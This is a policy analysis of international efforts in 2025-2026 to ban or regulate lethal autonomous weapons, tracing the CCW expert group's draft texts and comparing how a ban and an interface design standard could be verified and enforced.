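All three proposals would probably allow the imagined airfield battery to shoot at missiles in automatic mode. They would probably also allow the loitering munition that searches a marked area for one model of tank, if its operators could foresee and limit its effects. They differ on a drone that looks for people carrying rifles. The ICRC and the campaign would ban it however well it worked, but the 2023 articles would have allowed it if it could distinguish fighters from civilians and otherwise comply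 with the law.

None of these bans would clearly have saved the Tornado crew that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. A fighter jet is a military object by nature, and the battery's software matched the jet to the profile of a missile. The measures on design and training are the parts of the three proposals most relevant to that accident.

### "Prohibited" and "should"

The GGE worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The 18 December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has both tiers, but one is worded more strongly than the other.

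The draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. It also prohibits using one to attack civilians, or using one whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. These clauses are firm, but they add little to existing law, since it is already illegal to attack civilians with any weapon.

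The clauses on design-induced error use a weaker verb. To reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", states "should" provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", instructions and training. They should also test weapons in realistic simulations and prevent automation bias "as much as possible". A government could therefore field a battery with a confusing console and a crew trained for a week without violating these clauses, although it might still violate the law of war.

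Even as binding rules, these clauses would leave most details unsettled. The GGE's wording on interfaces is no more precise than Directive 3000.09's. The December draft does not limit how many weapons one person may supervise. It recommends limiting how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself, which could help keep attacks to a number the crew has time to check, but it gives no figure.

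States argued at length over which verbs to use. In an automatic transcript of 2 September 2026 from the United Nations (2026), Russia objected even to the words "it is prohibited" in the clause on attacking civilians, and preferred "must not". The chair replied that verbs were "something of a headache". In the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Ukraine wanted to strengthen the clauses on bias from "should" to "must". It argued that reducing bias is one of the precautions an army has a duty to take in an attack. Ukraine is fighting a war in which it relies heavily on drones, so wartime pressure does not always lead a government to resist such rules.

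### Four words about how the software behaves

The fiercest dispute over design was about the weapon's predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. None of these words appears in the December draft, but the chair had added all four by July 2026.

Pakistan argued that the clauses on accountability could not work without predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In its view, a commander can judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful only if she can foresee what the weapon will do (predictability) and it behaves consistently (reliability). After something goes wrong, investigators need records from which they can reconstruct what the software did (traceability) and reasons that a person can follow (explainability).

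The loss of the Tornado fits this argument fairly well. A rule on predictability might have forced the Army to correct the fault it had found in its own tests, or at least to train crews for it.

Russia called the concepts unclear and did not see how states would apply them. It said it was willing to help define them but could not accept them undefined. Britain partly agreed, saying that none of the terms had a distinct legal meaning, although engineers and governments widely used them. It suggested keeping explainability and dropping traceability as a separate term. Australia, France and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", because no weapon is perfectly predictable.

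A delegation from Utrecht University proposed a way around the dispute, pointing out that other clauses already covered much of what the disputed concepts meant. For example, a rule against weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate is a rule about predictability. Traceability was the concept those clauses covered least, so the delegation suggested adding a requirement that states keep operational logs, which an inspector could check for much more easily than "traceability".

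### What survived in September

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that kept the disputed concepts and explained them further. Switzerland, South Korea, Canada and others said they could accept it or were close to doing so. Brazil warned that diluting the text further would be "untenable", according to another United Nations (2026) transcript. The next night the group, including Brazil, adopted a weaker text by consensus.

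Human Rights Watch reports that the final version (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations or any of the four properties. The text also narrows the scope from all international law to IHL. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to states "including Russia and the United States". It does not say which state asked for which deletion, but Russia had publicly opposed the clause on the four properties and the paragraph on design and development.

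The clauses on interfaces, training and automation bias are probably still in the final report. Human Rights Watch does not list them among the deletions, and delegations were still discussing them on 2 September. The following week, the chair told a preparatory meeting that the report contained measures to reduce risk over a weapon's lifetime and measures on responsibility and accountability, the same two subjects under which these clauses appeared in December. But according to a United Nations transcript, he did not mention interfaces in his summary, so the clauses' exact wording in the final report is uncertain.

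The table compares the December draft with what the drafts, speeches and reactions indicate about the September text.

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Use "prohibited" | Kept, apparently with "must" instead of "prohibited" |
| Weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | Use "prohibited" | Apparently kept with "must", although the United States called the clause unclear and duplicative |
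| Making, acquiring or transferring unlawful autonomous weapons | States "shall refrain" | Removed on 3 September |
| Human control | "Needed"; states "should" limit targets, area, duration and number of engagements | Requirement kept as "control and human judgment"; the limit to military objects had gone by July |
| Design and development | States "must" take the rules into account | Removed |
| Legal reviews of new weapons | "Should" | "Must", according to each state's existing obligations |
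| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | Added by July, then removed |
| Testing and training | "Should" | Probably kept |
| Automation bias | "Should" prevent and mitigate | Probably kept |
| Understandable interfaces | "Should" provide | Probably kept |

For design-induced error, the most serious loss may be the reference to design and development. A note from the research institute SIPRI, posted on the UN disarmament office's page for the talks (UNODA, 2026), describes procurement as the phase in which requirements for human-machine interaction are specified. A text that covers only the use of weapons would apply to the interface only after the manufacturer has built it, when it is often too late to change much.

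The loss is limited, though. A state that has to understand a weapon's effects before using it still has a reason to design the weapon so that its effects can be understood. The deleted paragraph also only required states to take the other clauses into account during design, so where a clause said "should", states would only have had to consider a recommendation.

### Which weapons the September text covers

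The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. In a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair states for the record that whether a system fits this description depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' purpose or its primary function.

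On this reading, the imagined battery counts as an autonomous weapon even while its crew keeps it in semi-automatic mode. Patriot and Aegis would count too, since both have an automatic mode. Switching modes on the console therefore would not take a weapon outside the treaty. The definition differs from Directive 3000.09, under which the department can point out that it does not intend to use an autonomous capability.

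A definition this broad suits regulation better than a total ban, because a ban would also remove air defences whose crews approve every shot. An interface rule makes sense for both modes, because a crew always needs to see which mode it is using.

The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that people have chosen and a category within which the weapon chooses. The directive makes nearly the same distinction between a munition sent after a known column of six tanks and one sent to find any tank of that model. But neither text specifies how far the column may travel, or how many other tanks may join it, before the munition counts as making a new choice.

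In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari finds other uncertainties. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon to be "functionally integrated", but the final one requires only that they operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire. Sari suggests that a sensor or computer could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can contribute, and might then need a legal review. The chair thought the new wording meant the same as the old.

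Some governments think they conceded little by joining the consensus. Türkiye said it joined on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations, that "must" only reflects duties a state already has, and that human control need not be direct or constant. It added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. States can therefore agree on the phrase "control and human judgment" and still disagree about whether a person has to look at the target.

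Earlier in the talks, the chair had asked whether the required judgment could come before the weapon selects a target, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records. If a commander can satisfy the rule by choosing an area and a time limit, the most important screen is the one she uses to plan the mission. If someone has to judge each attack, the rule also has to cover the operator's screen and how much time the operator has to read it.

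### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which draws on an Associated Press report.

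Instead, the conference gave the GGE two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. A binding protocol is one possibility, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference's Swiss president told reporters that some delegations refused the word "negotiate" and accepted "develop" instead. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS, also quotes him as saying that the work would clarify which weapons can be prohibited and which can be regulated. So the two-tier approach continues under the new mandate. The group is due to meet next in March and in August and September 2027.

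The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules, according to RTS. Russia had explained in September that it considers existing law sufficient, sees no convincing argument for further prohibitions or restrictions, and expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. It accepts that humans should control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia also dragged out the talks in November.

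The United States raised more technical objections in September, saying that several paragraphs misstated IHL or went beyond the group's mandate. It was willing to work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting a weapon's effects, but opposed a new prohibition based on them because it thought existing prohibitions already covered the matter. The 2023 draft articles also relied on existing law.

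The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. It repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreed mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

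Most states supported negotiations on autonomous weapons. By September, 76 states had said they were ready to move to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were members of the CCW, about 55% of its 128 members. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But a vote for a general resolution does not commit a government to any particular ban, and in the CCW even a large majority cannot overrule the states that object.

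### Is a design standard easier to agree?

There is little evidence from 2026 that states which reject a ban would accept rules on interfaces and training as a compromise. Russia opposed the language on predictability and explainability, the paragraph on design and development, and any international rule on how people should control their weapons, as well as new prohibitions. Human Rights Watch holds the United States partly responsible for weakening the text in the same way.

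Directive 3000.09 already requires understandable interfaces and realistic tests, so the United States evidently does not object to such measures for its own forces. But a government may willingly set a standard that it can rewrite or waive and still refuse one that other states could accuse it of breaking. Britain also praised an American proposal in September to clarify how automation bias relates to accountability, which suggests that the United States was willing to keep some language on operator error.

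Non-binding design language was probably the easiest part to agree on because it only recommended good practice. The recommendation to provide understandable interfaces seems to have stayed in the text through a week in which states removed much else, whereas the ban on weapons that target people was not in the July draft. To prevent accidents, however, a design standard has to bind the armies that would otherwise ignore it, and binding standards met much the same resistance as the ban.

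Proposed bans and regulations both fared best when they added no new obligations. The firmest prohibitions repeat existing law, and legal reviews became a "must" only after the text specified that each state would follow its existing obligations. Supporters of design standards therefore can't assume that their proposal is more realistic just because it leaves the weapons in service.

More precise wording might address Russia's complaint that the terms are unclear. Instead of "explainable", a text could require the console to show the track's measured height and speed and to log what the operator saw. Or it could require a crew to reject a set number of planted false targets before the weapon enters service. But precise rules create another problem, because other states may ask for the results. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training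 data, and Russia objected that a clause on investigating incidents interfered in its internal affairs.

Dropping the proposed bans as a compromise would not necessarily help get design rules adopted either, because supporters of a ban were among the strongest defenders of those rules at the GGE. Stop Killer Robots wanted the measures on testing and training to become binding, and the ICRC called the requirements on testing, predictability and reliability essential. If the bans were dropped, some of these supporters might lose interest in the rest of the text, and Russia would still want each state to choose its own methods of control.

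The states that want both remedies could write a treaty outside the CCW, where no single state could veto it, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. The treaty could ban weapons that target people and also set detailed interface rules. Russia and the United States would probably stay out, so the rules would not bind the US Army, which operates most Patriot batteries, or the Russian army, which has been accused of letting a drone choose its own target in Ukraine.

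## Which is easier to verify, a ban or a design standard?

Each member of a treaty on autonomous weapons would want to know whether the others were obeying it. A ban is hard to verify in advance, because a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that waits for a pilot's order. A government can fairly easily check its own weapons against a design standard, but foreign inspectors would have to test crews and radars whose limits every army keeps secret.

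*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes the UN definition of verification, which is collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party to a treaty is keeping its obligations. National enforcement means a government making its own soldiers, officials and manufacturers obey a rule, for example through contracts, audits and criminal law. A state may enforce a rule strictly at home and still be unable to prove to a rival that it does.

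Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, considered verification effective if it revealed any militarily significant cheating early enough for the other side to respond. By that test, a ban needs more verification than most design rules. An army might win battles with thousands of secret autonomous drones, whereas a confusing console mainly endangers the army's own pilots and nearby civilians. Workload limits are an exception, since an army that breaks them can fly more drones with the same staff.

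### The software switch

Suppose an army has 400 small armed drones. An operator picks each target on a video screen, and the drone's software follows it until impact. Then a technician loads a program that picks the targets as well as following them, leaving the airframe, camera, computer and explosive unchanged. Gubrud and Altmann warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that such a conversion could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

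In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) concludes that proving in advance that a drone can't attack autonomously is "virtually impossible". Armed forces would not let foreign inspectors read their control software, and even if they did, they could upload another version after the inspectors left.

Earlier treaties mostly covered things that inspectors could count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked alike from outside although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Inspectors could therefore tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming through the canister, but software gives off no comparable signal.

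The Chemical Weapons Convention also relies on physical evidence. Its members have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Members may also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that nobody has ever held one. After Syria joined in 2013, international investigators found that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. Soil and blood samples showed which chemicals had hurt people, but drone wreckage, like that examined in Ukraine, may not show whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

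The closest precedent for the software switch is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. It allows a Claymore mine that a soldier sets off by hand but bans one set off by a tripwire. The treaty has no permanent inspection body to check which method soldiers use, though anyone who finds the mine can at least see a tripwire.

Gubrud and Altmann thought that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need long development and large tests, which a state would find hard to hide. Their argument is more convincing for swarms that attack warships than for small drones that attack people. An army could pass off many tests of a small drone as tests of target lock, which a ban would probably allow.

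### Records of each attack

Since inspectors can't prove beforehand that a drone will wait for a human, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether it did. Altmann's 2024 article adds details. The procedure has five steps:

1. When an operator orders an attack, her console records what she saw, her hands on the controls, her commands, and codes that identify her and the responsible commander.
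2. A computer turns the recording into a short code called a hash. If anyone later alters a single bit of the recording, it will no longer produce the same hash. A "glass box", a sealed device whose design is public, stores the hash and the time of the order.
3. A similar box on the drone records when the weapon fired and a hash of the drone's own data. The console also sends its code to this box over the radio link, which shows that the two were in contact.
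4. Inspectors from a treaty organization regularly collect the codes and check the boxes. The state keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, the organization asks for the recordings of some attacks, chosen at random or because someone has complained. It recomputes the hashes and checks that the order came before the shot.

An enemy can't learn anything about tactics from the codes, and the recordings stay secret until they are less useful to an enemy. Altmann expects the cost to be negligible compared with that of the drones, because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks.

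A hash proves only that nobody changed the recording after the computer sealed it. If the army feeds the console a staged video, the hash will still match. The army also keeps the glass boxes, so it has time to tamper with them. Nuclear inspectors have the same worry. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead, and the host country could partly take it apart. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes proving that such equipment is still genuine as an unsolved problem.

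Jamming is a more practical problem. Many drones in Ukraine destroy themselves when they attack, so an onboard data recorder would be lost with them. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station just before impact, but jamming often cuts the link then. A lawful drone that locked on from 500 metres away to a car selected by a human could therefore leave an incomplete record that looks like evidence of cheating.

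Gubrud and Altmann's proposed ban also includes interface standards. An operator would have to take an "unmistakable" action to order an attack, and might have to confirm it. The commander would need enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment.

### What else could inspectors check?

Mittelsteadt suggests opening only the part of the drone that fires the weapon. Inspectors would trace where that part gets its instructions, and the drone would pass if they could come only from the radio link to a human's console. If they could come from a part the state keeps closed, inspectors would assume that AI could give the order. This would let a state keep most of its software secret, and it suits a drone that launches missiles. But a drone that dives into its target attacks by steering, so inspectors would also have to examine the flight controls,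 unless the fuse needed a separate signal from the operator.

To detect later changes, Mittelsteadt would store a hash of the approved code or attach a sensor that monitors the faint radiation electronics give off as they run. He presents both as ideas for engineers to investigate.

Instead of checking software, states could limit hardware that inspectors can see. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, suggest that states worried about swarms that hunt people could prohibit all small armed drones, however intelligent. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. Inspectors could look for bomb bays or hard points, the mounts that hold weapons under a wing. But Altmann notes that around 40 countries already have armed drones and won't soon give them up. Soldiers can also tie a grenade to a hobby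 drone that has neither feature. A limit on flight time has a similar weakness, because a soldier can fit a larger battery in minutes.

Most recent technical work on verifying AI agreements concerns the data centres that train very large models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that most of the methods are not yet mature. They would also miss a drone whose recognition software runs on a small commercial computer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) is closer to the subject, although it leaves lethal weapons to a sequel. It proposes registering each autonomous military system with the exact state of its software. The next check would reveal any change made after the legal review, and the system could lose its approval. This method would suit a design standard well, because the register would show whether a crew is using the version that passed the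 trials, but a state could still break a ban between checks.

### An inspection under a ban

Suppose a treaty bans autonomous drones that target people, and inspectors visit an army that has 400 drones. They compare serial numbers with the register, test the glass boxes and download the codes. They count the consoles and radio links, then look at training schedules and test records.

The most suspicious thing inspectors are likely to find is software that recognises people, but this is weak evidence of a violation. The army can truthfully say that the software draws a box around each person on the operator's screen to help her search, a use the treaty allows.

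The recorded attacks tell the inspectors more. If the army carried out 2,000 attacks in a year, of which 40 were autonomous, a random sample of 100 has a good chance of including at least one of those 40:

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

This holds only if every attack is on the list and an autonomous attack leaves a visibly different record. The army could break the first condition by keeping a second fleet without glass boxes in an undeclared warehouse. It could break the second by having a soldier press "approve" for each target the software chose, so that every record shows a human command. It could also claim that the enemy destroyed the console and its recordings, which will often be true in a war, so the treaty would have to specify how many missing records count as a violation.

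The enemy may notice things that inspectors can't. Altmann lists reactions too fast for a human, and swarms that split into more groups than the operators could control. Suppose a unit with ten operators attacks 60 separate targets in one minute, and a proper check takes 45 seconds. The operators can have checked only about 13 of the targets, which would be good evidence that nobody properly considered most of them. But the enemy could not tell from this whether the drones attacked by themselves or tired operators approved every target, and the ban prohibits only the first.

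### An inspection under an interface standard

Suppose a treaty requires air-defence consoles to show the engagement mode and any IFF failure at all times, and requires crews to reject a set share of planted false targets. Inspectors visit the battery at the airfield.

Inspectors could check the display rules in an afternoon. A technician would change the mode and disconnect the IFF equipment while the inspectors watched the screen, where they could see a violation for themselves. The radar could stay off, so they would learn almost nothing of military value.

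The crew trial is much harder to arrange. If the army chooses the operators, it will send its best crew. Inspectors can't use their own people, who don't know the console. They could draw names from the duty roster on the morning of the trial, but they would then learn from the roster how many crews the army has and when those crews work.

It is also hard to decide who should write the scenarios. If the army writes them, they may be too easy. If a rival writes them, it can include the decoys it plans to use in a war and find out whether they work. A neutral laboratory could prepare several hundred and let the army remove any that would expose secrets, but the army would probably remove the hardest ones.

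Finally, the army could load special software for the trial. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in millions of its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Inspectors could compare a hash of the trial software with one from a battery in the field without seeing the code, but every update would need a new hash.

The trial results would help an enemy. If they showed that an operator needs 12 seconds to assess a track, an attacker would know that six objects arriving within a minute are more than she can handle. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" would hide this number, but a fail would still show the enemy which battery is weak. Newswav republished a 2026 article whose title describes this obstacle: *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI in weapons systems*.

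| | Ban on autonomous drones that target people | Interface standard for air-defence batteries |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can observe | Drones, consoles and links, but human control only through records of past attacks | Displays directly, but the crew's ability to catch errors only in a trial |
| How intrusive inspection must be | Regular visits to bases, boxes on every drone and console, and later access to recordings | Little for displays; for crew trials, access to rosters, software versions and performance against decoys |
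| How quickly a state could break out | Hours if the software is ready, much longer if the state still has to develop it | A day to shrink a crew, weeks or months to let its training lapse |
| How clear a violation would be | Clear if a drone fired without an order; disputable if records are missing or the approval was a formality | Clear if a required warning is missing; disputable if the rule only says "understandable" |
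| What is possible without inspection | Intelligence, examination of wreckage, witnesses and public condemnation | Purchasing rules, accident investigations, export conditions and buyers' own trials |

### When has arms control worked?

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed past attempts at arms control, from ancient rules against poison to modern treaties. They conclude that a restriction's success depends on whether states want it and whether it is feasible. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. Feasibility depends on a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, the ability to comply, some way to see what other states are doing, and how many states must take part.

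A ban on drones that target people could attract support, because many people find such weapons horrible and their military value may be limited. It would also be fairly clear what the ban prohibits. But compliance is hard to see, and many parties would have to take part because the technology is cheap. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* reports that armed groups have already used drones in at least nine African countries.

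An interface standard would have no single clear line, since it would consist of dozens of technical rules. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans usually last better than complicated rules. The exceptions include the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which had only two parties and governed what they built and deployed in peacetime. Rules for displays would have part of the same advantage, because manufacturers build consoles mostly in peacetime. But limits on workload would apply during fighting, when Scharre and Lamberth would expect complicated rules to fail.

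### Can stigma replace inspectors?

Supporters of a ban often reply that it doesn't need inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect, although none of these bans has a system for checking compliance. On this view, governments avoid a weapon to protect their reputations once most of the world regards it as shameful.

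In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They consider such agreements fragile. Yet they recommend a treaty outside the CCW, like the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They argue that this ban made using the weapons more damaging to a state's reputation, but Russia and Ukraine, which did not join, have used them openly.

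Scharre and Lamberth are more sceptical about shame and think fear of retaliation is what restrains armies at war. Trager, in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that the UN talks have helped make autonomous weapons seem immoral, but expects the norm against them to weaken once effective versions spread. He would concentrate on keeping advanced versions from spreading.

Stigma also requires someone to notice the violation. Campaigners can photograph a mine or an unexploded cluster bomblet, and the independent Landmine Monitor collects such evidence. A photograph of a drone strike doesn't show whether a person or the software chose the target. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. According to Lawfare, an online magazine on security law, a senior Turkish official denied that the drone had worked this way. Outsiders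 can't easily settle such a dispute without records like those in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, and a government that can plausibly deny a violation has less reason to fear stigma.

Public pressure would do even less to enforce a design standard in advance, since few people will protest against a badly labelled display before it has caused a death.

### Enforcing a design standard at home

Supporters of design standards can answer that the standards need less foreign inspection than a ban, because governments already have ways to enforce them. A procurement office can refuse to pay for a console that fails its trial. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes how a legal reviewer who rejects a weapon can list the corrections needed to pass a second review. Governments also have a selfish reason to enforce the standards, which protect their own pilots whether or not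 their enemies comply.

That incentive is weaker when the victims are foreign civilians. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that found a likely cause was old data in the American targeting system, Maven, which still listed the site as a military compound. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover such an attack if people chose the target. A rule requiring every target file to show the age of its information would address the problem. The Pentagon could check its own software for this without revealing how Maven works, but foreigners would have to trust that it had done so.

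A ban, too, can be enforced domestically. The mine treaty requires its members to punish violations under national law, and Gubrud and Altmann would also require soldiers to refuse to take part in autonomous attacks and to report them. The duty to report could expose a secret fleet that inspectors had missed, but only in a country where soldiers can safely report their superiors.

A government can use export rules to apply either remedy abroad. It could refuse to sell drones with software that selects people as targets. It could also sell an air-defence battery only to buyers that train their crews to a set pass mark, and withhold software updates if the training stops. This would give it some influence over countries that depend on foreign suppliers, but none over those that build their own weapons.
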